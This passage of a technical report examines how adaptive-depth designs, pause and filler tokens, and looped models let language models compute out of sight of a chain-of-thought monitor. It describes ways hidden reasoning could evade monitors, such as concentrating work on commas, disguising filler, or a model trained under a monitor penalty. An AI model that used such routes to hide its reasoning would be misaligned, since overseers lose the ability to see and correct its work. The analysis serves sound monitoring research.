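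Kaplan's results also show how misleading that standard can be. On a 28-layer model, 96% of tokens in arithmetic answers could exit at half depth while meeting the target for acceptable tokens, but only 8% in Chinese explanations could. When Kaplan checked the arithmetic, three models that each solved all 60 problems at full depth got only 10, 12 and 28 right with early exit at a confidence threshold of 0.7. A typical answer was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those contained the result, so errors in those five hardly affected the average.

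*SpecBound* (2026) tries to correct false confidence in shallow layers. It divides a layer's raw scores by a temperature, T = 1 + α(1 − l/L), before turning them into probabilities. Here l is the layer, L is the number of layers and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the temperature at layer 24 of 60 is 1.6, which flattens the probabilities and makes an exit harder. At the last layer, the temperature is 1 and has no effect.

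### Exit depth as a signal of effort

A system with early exit could log the layer at which each token exited. A monitor could then check whether the model had used an unusual amount of hidden computation to produce a stretch of bland text.

The best evidence that depth tracks effort comes from models without early exit. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's predicted probabilities with the last layer's. It called a token "deep-thinking" if the two first came close in roughly the last 15% of layers. Words such as "and" tended to settle early, while answers or numbers after an equals sign tended to settle late. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, accuracy had an average correlation of 0.687 with the share of deep-thinking tokens and −0.594 with answer length. But the paper sorted answers into five groups and correlated the group averages,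 which usually gives a much stronger correlation than using single answers.

Other studies disagree about whether harder tasks use more layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that easier tasks need fewer layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured how much each layer mattered to the answer and found that models used no more depth on harder mathematics problems or on questions with more steps. Both findings can be true, since a prediction may settle in a late layer because two words are nearly tied, even if it required no long calculation.

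Many tokens would also look suspicious without good reason. In the coding example from Elhoushi and colleagues, the word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) finds that in five of six models, more than half of tokens settle in the last quarter of the layers. For gpt-oss-20B, the median token settles 87% of the way through the layers. Wei and colleagues rated that model the best suited to early exit of the six they tested with the ideal rule, but they compared whole sets of output scores, which can be similar long before the top token is fixed.

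A shallow exit doesn't prove that a token was easy either, as Kaplan's arithmetic results show. None of these studies gave exit depths to a monitor, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether exit depths help a monitor catch bad behaviour. A log of them might still help pick out passages to examine by other means.

### Does exit training make the middle layers readable?

Researchers can use the logit lens to try to read an intermediate layer by passing its vector through the output head. This works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token for more than half the layers.

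LayerSkip's training makes a model's middle layers fairly good at predicting the next token through the ordinary output head. Elhoushi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At the middle layer, the training reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1,900 to 8.12 in Llama 2 7B and from about 110,000 to 12.2 in Llama 3 8B.

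But the next token may reveal little about the reasoning. Suppose a model working on the bottle puzzle is about to write "The answer is 9". Exit training pushes its middle layers to predict "The", while the 102 it has calculated may be elsewhere in the same vector. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes a similar problem with trained readouts, which can "skip ahead" to the final output and miss what the layer currently represents. Exit training teaches the model itself to predict the output early, so it could conceivably make intermediate results harder to find.

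A model's middle layers can sometimes reveal more than its text does. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used the logit lens to recover English words from a model's encoded reasoning. The model had not been trained for early exit, so the result doesn't show whether such training would help.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat coherent-looking words as only a first check on whether a layer is readable. Their question-answering test would give stronger evidence. If every layer-24 vector in the 60-layer model passed that test, the longest unreadable stretch would be the 36 layers above it, with a depth of 3,096. No published study appears to have run such a test on models with and without exit training, and lower perplexity is not a substitute for one.

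### Spending the savings on more layers

A developer who saves computation through early exit may use it to run a deeper model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Kaplan estimated speedups of 1.13 to 1.31 times for six kinds of text, excluding arithmetic, which early exit ruined. If the 60-layer model achieved the 1.31 times speedup, its developer could add 18 layers and generate text at about the same speed as before. The average depth would hardly change, but the maximum depth would rise from 5,160 to 78 × 86 = 6,708.

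There is no direct evidence that developers are doing this, and Sheffield and colleagues found no significant growth in the depth of open models. The extra layers would also take up memory and make training more expensive. They might not add much reasoning either, because *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that deeper models tend to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. Still, a developer could report a lower average depth for the new model even though its maximum depth had risen by 30%.

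## Mixture-of-depths: routing some tokens around layers

Mixture-of-depths lets a token skip one layer and still go through the next, whereas in an early-exit model a token that stops at layer 24 never reaches the layers above. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as a way to reduce computation while keeping the total predictable. The developer fixes the total in advance, which suits current chips, and the model learns which tokens to use it on.

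### How the router selects tokens

Raposo and colleagues treat a layer's attention and small network as one block, which a token either goes through or skips. In front of each routed block sits a router, which works as follows:

1. The router multiplies each token's vector, x, by a list of learned weights and adds up the products. This gives the token a single score, r.
2. The developer has already set the block's capacity, the number of tokens it can process. In the best-performing setup, the capacity was 256 in texts of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%.
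3. The block takes the 256 tokens with the highest scores. This step is called top-k selection.
4. For each selected token, the block calculates an update, f, and the new vector is x + r × f. Every other token takes the residual bypass, which means that it keeps x unchanged.

Because the router's score r multiplies the block's update, training can adjust the router together with the rest of the network. Selected tokens attend only to one another, so at 12.5% capacity the block makes 1/64 of the usual comparisons between tokens.

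Top-k selection is a problem when the model generates text one token at a time, because whether a token makes the top k can depend on the scores of later tokens. Suppose a block has room for one of the eight tokens in "There are 9 bottles on each shelf." During training, the whole sentence is available, so the router can compare all eight scores and select "9", which has the highest. During generation, the router has to decide whether to send "9" through the block before "shelf" has a score.

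Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds a term to the training objective that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a threshold and all other scores below it, which worsened performance on the main objective by 0.2 to 0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict from a token's vector whether the token would make the top k. This network soon reached 97 to 99% accuracy.

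Either way, the model now routes each token independently, so the capacity is no longer a hard limit. About 12.5% of tokens should still go through the layer, but the rule allows ten in a row to do so.

### Savings reported in 2024 and since

Raposo and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Some matched the best ordinary model trained on the same budget and could generate text over 50% faster. Others improved on the ordinary model's training objective by up to 1.5%. When the router picked tokens at random, the model did far worse than an ordinary one.

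A more recent comparison suggests that the advantage may shrink as models grow. In *X-MoD*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the original design and ordinary transformers that used the same average number of parameters per token. Mixture-of-depths had a lower loss, meaning it predicted text better, by 0.081 with 556 million active parameters, 0.065 with 936 million and 0.029 with 1.65 billion. The larger models also had larger training budgets, so size may not be the only cause.

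Adding layer skipping to an already trained model seems to save less compute. *What Layers When* (2025) reports savings of up to 15% on long reasoning tasks while keeping more than 90% of the original accuracy.

In the original design, when a token skips a block, later tokens cannot attend to it at that block. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for running layer-skipping models, avoids this gap in the KV cache by calculating keys and values even for tokens that skip the rest of the layer. This slightly reduces the compute saved but adds no depth, because the keys and values come from a vector that the layer has not updated.

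### Sixty blocks, half of them routed

Suppose every second block of the 60-layer example model has a router with 12.5% capacity. Every token goes through the 30 ordinary blocks and any others whose routers select it, so a token can go through anywhere from 30 to 60 blocks. The average is 30 + 30 × 0.125 = 33.75 blocks, or 56% of the original compute. At 86 steps per block, the maximum depth is still about 5,160 steps.

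The average of 33.75 also understates how much serial computation can contribute to a typical token. A token that skips block 40 can still use what block 40 computed for earlier tokens, because it can attend to those tokens at block 41, which every token goes through. A hidden calculation can therefore pass from token to token and use every block, even if no single token goes through all of them.

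Such a calculation needs a selected token at each of the 30 routed blocks, and each token must be either the same one used at the previous routed block or a later one. If selections are scattered evenly, the next selected token is on average seven tokens later, so thirty moves take about 210 tokens. Most texts longer than a few paragraphs would therefore contain a hidden path through all 60 blocks. Nobody has shown that models use these paths for long reasoning.

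### Spending the savings on depth

With the original compute budget of 60 blocks per token, the same scheme could support 60 ÷ 0.5625, or about 106 blocks. Half would be ordinary and half routed, so each token would use the compute of 53 + 53 × 0.125 = 59.6 ordinary blocks on average. The maximum depth would rise from 5,160 to 106 × 86, or about 9,100. The number of blocks might be slightly higher, since attention in a routed block uses less than an eighth of the usual compute.

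Raposo and colleagues found that the best mixture-of-depths model for a given training budget used as much computation per forward pass as the best ordinary model. It was therefore best to use all of the computation saved by routing to make the network bigger, and they report that adding depth worked better than adding width. They measured performance by next-token prediction, which gives little evidence about whether the extra blocks carried longer chains of reasoning.

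Alternating ordinary and routed blocks can't quite double the number of layers for the same compute, because half the layers still process every token. Dong and colleagues removed this limit by placing many routed layers between one ordinary layer and the next. In the most extreme design in their main comparison, each routed layer processes one token in 16, so 48 routed layers use about as much compute as three ordinary ones.

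The table compares their largest models. The depths are estimates from Sheffield and colleagues' formula, adjusted because fewer tokens take part in attention at each routed layer.

| Design | Total layers | Average layers per token | Estimated maximum depth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 28 | 28 | 2,130 | 2.531 |
| Mixture-of-depths | 49 | 28 | 3,650 | 2.502 |
| X-MoD, one token in 8 | 161 | 28 | 11,800 | 2.359 |
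| X-MoD, one token in 16 | 298 | 28 | 21,500 | 2.322 |

The deepest model exceeds the ceiling of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give for open models with a written chain of thought, although it has under 15 billion parameters in total. Dong and colleagues also trained a narrower model with 412 layers. The extra layers increase memory use more than processing time. In a smaller version of the comparison, the 298-layer model processed input text at 96% of the ordinary model's speed, but training it took more than twice the memory.

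These models typically fall short of the maximum, because successive routed layers select mostly different tokens and attention at each layer reaches only the selected ones. In the 298-layer design, neighbouring layers share roughly a hundred tokens in a text of 32,768, and a calculation can pass from layer to layer through those tokens. The longest real path is therefore probably well above 28 layers and below 298.

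The lower loss doesn't show that serial depth helped, because the 298-layer model also had about nine times as many parameters as the ordinary one and trained on almost 1.8 times as much text. The same training budget covered more text because each token took little more than half as much compute to process.

### Mixture-of-Recursions

Developers can also route some tokens through the same layers more than once. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate first and last layer and puts a shared block of layers between them. Every token goes through the shared block once, and a router then decides which tokens go through it again, whereas uniformly looped models give every token the same number of passes.

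Bae and colleagues tried two kinds of router. In expert-choice routing, each pass processes the highest-scoring tokens from those still active, and a token that drops out can't return. With three passes, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds go through the second and one-third go through the third. In token-choice routing, the router sets each token's number of passes at the start.

"Mixture-of-Recursions" tested models based on ordinary transformers of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with a limit of two, three or four passes. In the main comparison, an ordinary model with 315 million parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, averaged 42.3% on six benchmarks. A two-pass model with 167 million parameters, trained with the same amount of compute, averaged 43.1%.

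The two-pass model needed less computation per token, so it was trained on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When both models were trained on 20 billion, it still scored 42.9% with 25% less training computation. With training computation held fixed, more passes did not help. Three passes scored 42.6% and four scored 41.6%, but those models also had fewer parameters. Token-choice routing with three passes scored only 40.0%.

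These experiments mostly used repetition to save parameters, and a full run had about as many layers as the ordinary model, so the maximum depth hardly changed. But the compute saved when some tokens take fewer passes could be used to raise the maximum number of passes. Suppose the 60-layer model had separate first and last layers and a shared block of 29 layers that ran up to three times. With the three-pass proportions above, the average token would go through 2 + 29 × 2 = 60 layers, using the same compute as in the original model. The maximum would be 2 + 29 × 3 = 89 layers, or a depth of 7,654, and the developer would need to store only 31 layers of weights.

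The choice of KV cache changes which tokens can use the deeper results:

- In recursion-wise caching, each pass stores keys and values for its active tokens, and those tokens attend only to one another. A token on its third pass can build on the third pass of an earlier token.
- In recursive sharing, every pass reads the keys and values from the first pass. A token's later passes then work mostly in isolation, since other tokens can't read their results within the shared block.

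Neither method lengthens the longest path, because neither sends a late result back to an earlier pass. Sharing does remove many routes by which tokens could combine deep results, and with three passes it lowered the average score from 42.6% to 41.9%. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a different cache, in which later passes overwrite the entries from earlier ones and depth can grow with the length of the text.

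In a later design, *T-LoopFormer* (2026), the user sets the maximum number of passes when running the model, so the weights alone no longer determine the maximum depth. For designs with variable-length forward passes, Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure to track is the highest depth used in practice, and that the rough distribution of depths could also be informative.

### What a log of routing decisions would show

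In the 60-block example, a developer could record 30 yes-or-no decisions for every token. The log would show how many blocks each token went through, but not what those blocks computed. It would be most useful to a monitor if the tokens that went through more blocks were the ones where the model was doing difficult reasoning.

Preliminary analyses by Raposo and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They link heavy processing to high-entropy predictions, in which the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Those predictions may be harder, but as with tokens that settle in late layers, the cause may just be a near-tie between words.

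*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) studied models that vary the number of experts per token, which changes the amount of computation but not its depth. With top-k selection, tokens that were harder to predict received more experts. But the first token in the text received about ten, apparently because of its position. With a threshold instead of top-k, computation peaked at tokens of medium difficulty.

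Other routers also give a lot of computation to tokens that mean little to a reader. In *What Layers When*, early layers favoured punctuation and the start-of-text marker, while deeper layers concentrated on words with more content. Bae and colleagues argue that tokens more important to the meaning get more passes. In their example, "People" and "Drugs" took three passes, but "and" and a line break took two, while many words with more meaning took fewer.

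Raposo and colleagues suggest why a router's scores need not track difficulty. In their design, when a token skips a block, later tokens cannot attend to it in that block. The router may therefore select a comma because later tokens will need to attend to it, even if the token right after the comma is easy to predict.

A layer count also doesn't show which layers ran. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested layer-skipping models with harmful requests designed to get round safety training. An ordinary Llama model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the requests, while two layer-skipping versions did so for 41.67% and 31.25%. Restoring a single skipped layer made answers safer in some cases and less safe in others. Even when earlier layers contained detectable signs of harmful intent, running or skipping one later layer could change whether the model answered safely.

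Some of the increase may reflect a general drop in refusals. The ordinary model refused 21.88% of harmless requests from the same benchmark, while the worse of the two layer-skipping versions refused 5.47%. But the tests with restored layers show that routing itself affects safety. This effect would not show up in a log of only how much computation each token received, though a full record of which layers ran might help.

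### Could depth collect on uninformative tokens?

Routers can concentrate computation on a few tokens without any pressure to hide it. Dong and colleagues normally lower a token's score each time a routed layer selects it. When they removed this correction from one of their designs, the share of tokens selected by both of two neighbouring layers, out of those selected by either, rose from about 15% to 81%, and many tokens went through all 16 routed layers in a row. This model also predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer, so developers have a reason to prevent this kind of concentration.

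A router might concentrate multi-step reasoning on commas or line breaks, but this is conjecture. Later tokens can attend to a comma as easily as to a number, so training on next-token prediction might well lead the model to store intermediate results at commas. If a developer also penalized suspicious reasoning in the text, reinforcement learning might favour doing more of the reasoning at such tokens. None of these studies tested for either effect, and none gave routing decisions to a monitor.

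Concentrating computation this way would not raise the maximum depth, which is 60 blocks in the example regardless of where the computation happens. It could make the computation harder to notice, because the visible text at that point would be a comma. Heavy processing at a comma might stand out in a routing log, but not in a model like the one in *What Layers When*, which already gives punctuation extra computation in the early layers.

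## Pause and filler tokens: more computation without more layers

Early exit and mixture-of-depths change how many layers a token goes through. Pause tokens keep that number the same and give the model extra tokens to compute with. A developer or user inserts them between the question and the answer, often as a row of dots.

### Extra columns in the grid

In the grid of tokens and layers, each added dot is another column. A model that answers straight after a 100-token question computes 100 vectors at each layer, and adding 50 dots raises that to 150. The dots themselves contain no information, but attention can bring information from the question into their vectors. The answer token then attends to the results through the KV cache. As Redwood Research's blog explains, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the filler has to come after the question to help.

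Suppose a customer wants the total number of bottles in eight deliveries, each with its own crate count and crate size. The model could do one multiplication at each of eight dots, all at the same time, and add up the results in later layers. Dots help much less with the original bottle puzzle, because each operation needs the previous result, and a result can only move up through the layers.

Writing "102" as text gets round this limit by returning the result to the first layer. A dot also enters at the first layer, but it would have been the same dot whatever the model had calculated. It therefore carries nothing back. (A model that picks from an invented vocabulary does send information back through its choices, which makes that a different kind of design.)

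Filler tokens add very little depth. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the 60-layer example model takes 52 + 10 + 17 = 79 steps per layer on a text of 1,024 tokens, or 4,740 in total. Adding filler to bring the text to 2,048 tokens doubles the number of positions but raises the total only to 4,800, an increase of 1.3%. If the developer already reports depth at the model's maximum length, filler within that length doesn't change the reported figure.

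Written reasoning allows far more sequential computation than filler tokens do. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that M written tokens in a model with L layers allow roughly M × L operations in sequence. In a 60-layer model, 50 written tokens therefore allow about 3,000 sequential operations, while 50 dots allow about 60.

### Trained pause tokens

Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to use the extra columns. They added a pause token to the vocabulary and trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. In the pause versions, pause tokens filled 10% of the positions in each training text, scattered at random. The models processed these tokens but did not have to predict them. During fine-tuning on each task, the researchers put 10 or 50 pause tokens after the question and ignored the model's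 output until the last pause token.

The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage, and 8 points on a test of common sense. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. These results fit the theory that pauses add parallel work, since searching a passage is easier to split into independent parts than solving a word problem. However, one comparison between tasks is weak evidence.

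Pauses had to be part of pretraining to help much. When Goyal and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and GSM8K scores fell. Putting ordinary full stops in front of a standard model's answers had no effect. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best, and the gain disappeared with 50.

### Ordinary dots

Filler tokens are ordinary text, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, that the developer has not trained the model to use as a pause. Kshitij Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reports that they did not help the early commercial models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

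Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether this was a limit of transformers or only of those models. They trained a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and tens are dropped. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10 + 73 + 27 gives 00.

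A model can use filler dots to check whether any three of four numbers sum to zero. Four numbers form six pairs, so six dots can each add up one pair in parallel, in a single layer. The next layer checks whether any remaining number cancels a pair's sum, and the answer token then attends to any dot with a match.

On lists of 12 numbers, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the model without dots made five times as many passes through its training data. On a second puzzle, which required reversing a transformation of the input and then counting pairs, it scored 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning.

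The model behind these scores had unusual training. Half its examples showed the pair sums written out in a fixed order, which taught it a method it could carry out in parallel using the dots. When trained only on dots, the model did no better than without them. When each step in the written examples instead depended on the result of the previous one, as is usual in human reasoning, the model learned nothing it could apply to the dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, though nothing in the architecture prevented it.

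### The exact limits of padding

Theorists have since shown that, with enough extra tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a fixed-depth circuit can, however wide the circuit. But no reasonable number of extra tokens can substitute for more depth.

The exact results use classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. AC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays constant and whose size grows polynomially with the input length n. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which test whether more than a set number of their inputs are 1. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰ but provably not in AC⁰.

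London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied models whose vectors grow in proportion to log n:

- If each number in a vector has a fixed count of bits, a model with polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. Without them it can solve strictly fewer.
- If the count of bits also grows with log n, the model with pause tokens can solve exactly those in TC⁰. Nobody has proved that it needs the pause tokens, because mathematicians lack good enough tools for showing what TC⁰ circuits of a given size cannot do.

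London and Kanade's proof of the strict gap in the first case assumes that the weights can be chosen separately for each input length. If a single procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, the proof requires more than polynomially many pause tokens.

London and Kanade's construction gives each gate and each wire of the circuit its own pause token. One transformer layer copies the gates' inputs to the wire tokens, and the next layer combines them, so 60 transformer layers can imitate 30 layers of circuit. Adding more pauses makes the circuit wider, but not deeper than 30 layers. London and Kanade also prove, for the fixed-bit case, that for any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower model can't solve even with polynomially many pauses.

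They then trained two-layer models on parity. Without pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every token attend to the whole string kept accuracy near perfect up to about 200 bits, and pause tokens did better still. In an ordinary language model, only the last token of a question can attend to all of it, and pauses add more tokens that can. None of the models learned the task at any length without extra training labels for their intermediate results.

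Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reached TC⁰ in a different way, using a simplified form of attention that reads only the best-matching tokens. To check a statement about three positions in a text of length n, their model uses n³ padding tokens, one for each combination of positions.

They also showed that a transformer with polynomial padding that repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to (log n)ᵈ can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class whose circuits may have depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. Looping therefore lets a transformer solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point of a network to another. Most theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no amount of padding alone would be enough to solve it for networks of every size.

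One way to check whether two points in a network are connected is to start with single links and double the length of the known routes in each round. A network of 1,024 points takes 10 rounds, and one of 2,048 points takes 11. A model with a fixed number of layers can only run a limited number of rounds, but a looped model can add another when the network grows. However, the construction behind Merrill and Sabharwal's result uses padding proportional to the cube of the number of points, which is over a billion tokens for 1,024 points.

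### Recent models use filler without training

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, found that newer commercial models benefit from filler, although no one has reported training them to use it. Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and made models answer without a chain of thought. Each prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler and 51% with the numbers 1 to 300 inserted between the problem and the answer. Strings of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well.

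Repeating the problem five times also raised the score to 51%. Repetition helped weaker models more reliably than counting did, perhaps because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability existed for over a year before anyone documented it.

Greenblatt estimates that repetition makes the no-CoT time horizon on these problems about 1.3 times as long. Gould and colleagues measured a yearly doubling of the horizon on a broader set of tasks, and at that rate a 1.3-fold increase takes about five months. Filler therefore adds modestly to a capability that is growing quickly for other reasons. The extra tokens may help only with arithmetic, which most of the problems involve.

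Two groups published larger tests in July 2026. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models 1,000 nested arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and 1,000 multiplication problems with four-digit numbers. The filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
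|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from filler, with its arithmetic accuracy rising from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, it had to write the filler itself because its interface did not let the researchers supply it, which may have skewed which answers they could count. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic right without filler, so these problems were too easy to show what filler does for the strongest models.

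Some of the benefit may come from something other than extra calculation. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when they blocked it from attending to any earlier tokens, including the question, so the model can't have been using those filler tokens to work on the problem. They may have changed how the model spread its attention, or prompted it to answer differently. Greenblatt had checked a simpler version of this concern by telling Opus 4.5 that the tokens were distractors, which made almost no difference.

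### Looking inside the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can work on the question itself during filler tokens. With filler, the open model DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on one-fact sums, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 improved much less on sums of two facts, from 21% to 24%.

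The researchers then took pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact. They ran the model on one question and replaced the keys and values stored at its 100 dots with those from the other question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots held information specific to the question, and the model used it.

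The equation results are compatible with the claim that filler adds no depth. Each equation is a chain in which one value leads to the next until the answer. Parallel columns shouldn't help with a chain, but this one was short enough to fit within the existing layers. Without dots, the model worked through the values in order, from earlier to later layers, at the answer token. With dots, Brauer and colleagues found the values in the same order of layers, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it.

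So filler seems to help a model succeed at more hidden serial reasoning without raising the maximum its depth allows. This may also explain a later result by Greenblatt, cited by Brauer and colleagues, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

### Padding and looping together

A looped model can use extra positions and extra depth at once. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the two as complementary, with padding expanding the workspace and recurrence adding sequential depth. Suppose the 60-layer model ran its middle 40 layers four times, so that each token went through 10 + 4 × 40 + 10 = 180 layers. The formula then gives these maximum depths:

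| Design | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens, half of them padding |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, no looping | 4,740 | 4,800 |
| 180 layers, with looping | 14,220 | 14,400 |

Padding doubles the number of vectors computed and looping triples it, so together they multiply it by six. Nearly all of the added depth comes from the loops.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes LOTUS, a model that reasons in a set of working positions holding continuous vectors instead of a written chain of thought. Each loop refines the vectors in place, so more loops don't lengthen the sequence. Earlier methods for reasoning in hidden vectors did worse than written reasoning in models above 1 billion parameters, and the gap widened with size. LOTUS matched written reasoning at 3 billion parameters, and its reasoning phase took less time.

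LOTUS hides more from a monitor than adding dots to an ordinary model does, because its positions replace the written steps instead of supplementing them. Written reasoning still has an advantage in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal show that padded models whose number of loops grows no faster than a power of log n can solve only problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve quickly, and theorists believe that a long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside it. But a 3-billion-parameter model does as well without the text, which suggests that many everyday chains of thought don't need all the serial steps that writing allows.

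Diffusion language models fill in many blank positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that these blanks, which are already part of the design, can serve the same purpose as padding.

### A visible sign with nothing to read

A monitor can easily flag three hundred dots before an answer, and a developer can delete them to see whether the answer changes. Reasoning within the ordinary layers leaves no such trace. But the dots show only that the model had room for extra computation. They look the same whether the model used them to add two numbers, to consider how its answer would be received, or for nothing. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler could help a model follow a simple hidden rule alongside its main task.

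Filler tokens are also easy to disguise. Pfau and colleagues note that any text, such as a repeat of the question, can serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce and comes before something harder. Many assistants restate a question before they answer it. Even an honest chain of thought gives the model token positions where it could do other computation.

It is less clear whether models learn to use filler tokens for extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two questions at a time and rewarded it for getting the second right, while a monitor penalized any work on the second that appeared in its reasoning about the first. The model wrote empty text instead of hiding the work in harmless-looking text, and replacing the empty text with a single random token did not reduce its accuracy. They also tried to train the model to get more out of plain filler, but saw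 no lasting benefit. These failures are on one model, and developers have a commercial reason to keep trying, since a chip can process a block of fixed tokens together much faster than a model can write the same number one by one.

In 2025, London and Kanade judged that pause tokens pose a limited risk of deception, mainly because pauses help only with work that splits into parallel parts and models rarely see examples of such work in training. The first reason still holds in theory, but the second now looks weak because recent models use filler without those training examples. Kimi K2.5 also wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues showed it examples and told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%.

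A monitor with access to the model's activations can recover some of what the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracted what was common to all questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model. For questions the studied model had answered correctly, the second model named the hidden intermediate values 82 to 94% of the time without seeing the question, depending on the task and the studied model.

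Each hidden value was a number or a name, which the logit lens is well suited to finding. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. No model in the tests was trying to hide its work. Outside auditors can't use the method on closed models, because it needs the full set of activations.

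## Recurrent depth in open models: Huginn, Ouro and Loopie

Recurrent depth runs each token through the same layers repeatedly before the model outputs anything. This raises the model's maximum depth, whereas filler tokens add positions and barely change it. Among open models, Huginn can loop dozens of times, Ouro loops four times and Loopie loops twice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth too, but outsiders can inspect the internals of only the open models.

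### How Huginn repeats its core

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn to test whether a model could do more computation on a token instead of writing more tokens. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight stored layers. The first two, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors. The next four form the core, which the model can repeat any number of times. The last two, called the coda, turn the result into a prediction.

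A forward pass with r loops works like this:

1. The prelude processes the tokens, x, and produces a vector for each one: e = P(x).
2. Each token gets a starting state, s₀, made of random numbers.
3. In every loop, the core combines e with the previous state and calculates a new one: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
4. After the last loop, the coda converts the final state into probabilities for the next token: p = C(sᵣ).

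Feeding in e at every loop keeps the original text available however much the state has changed. Together with the random start, this helps the state converge to the same point regardless of its initial value.

In the bottle puzzle, the core could work out 102 in one loop and subtract 30 in the next, using the same four layers. An ordinary model would have to multiply in one set of layers and subtract in a later set. Huginn can send a result back to the bottom of the core without turning it into text, which an ordinary model's fixed grid doesn't allow.

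Geiping and colleagues drew the loop count at random during training. It averaged about 32, with most draws below that and a few far above. As a result, users can choose the number of loops when running the model.

The user can also let each token stop looping once its prediction settles. After every loop, the software compares the next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop and stops when the difference falls below a small threshold. Huginn needed no extra training for this, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. Stopping this way lowers the average depth, but a token whose prediction keeps changing can still use every loop, as in early exit.

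### From 8 stored layers to 260

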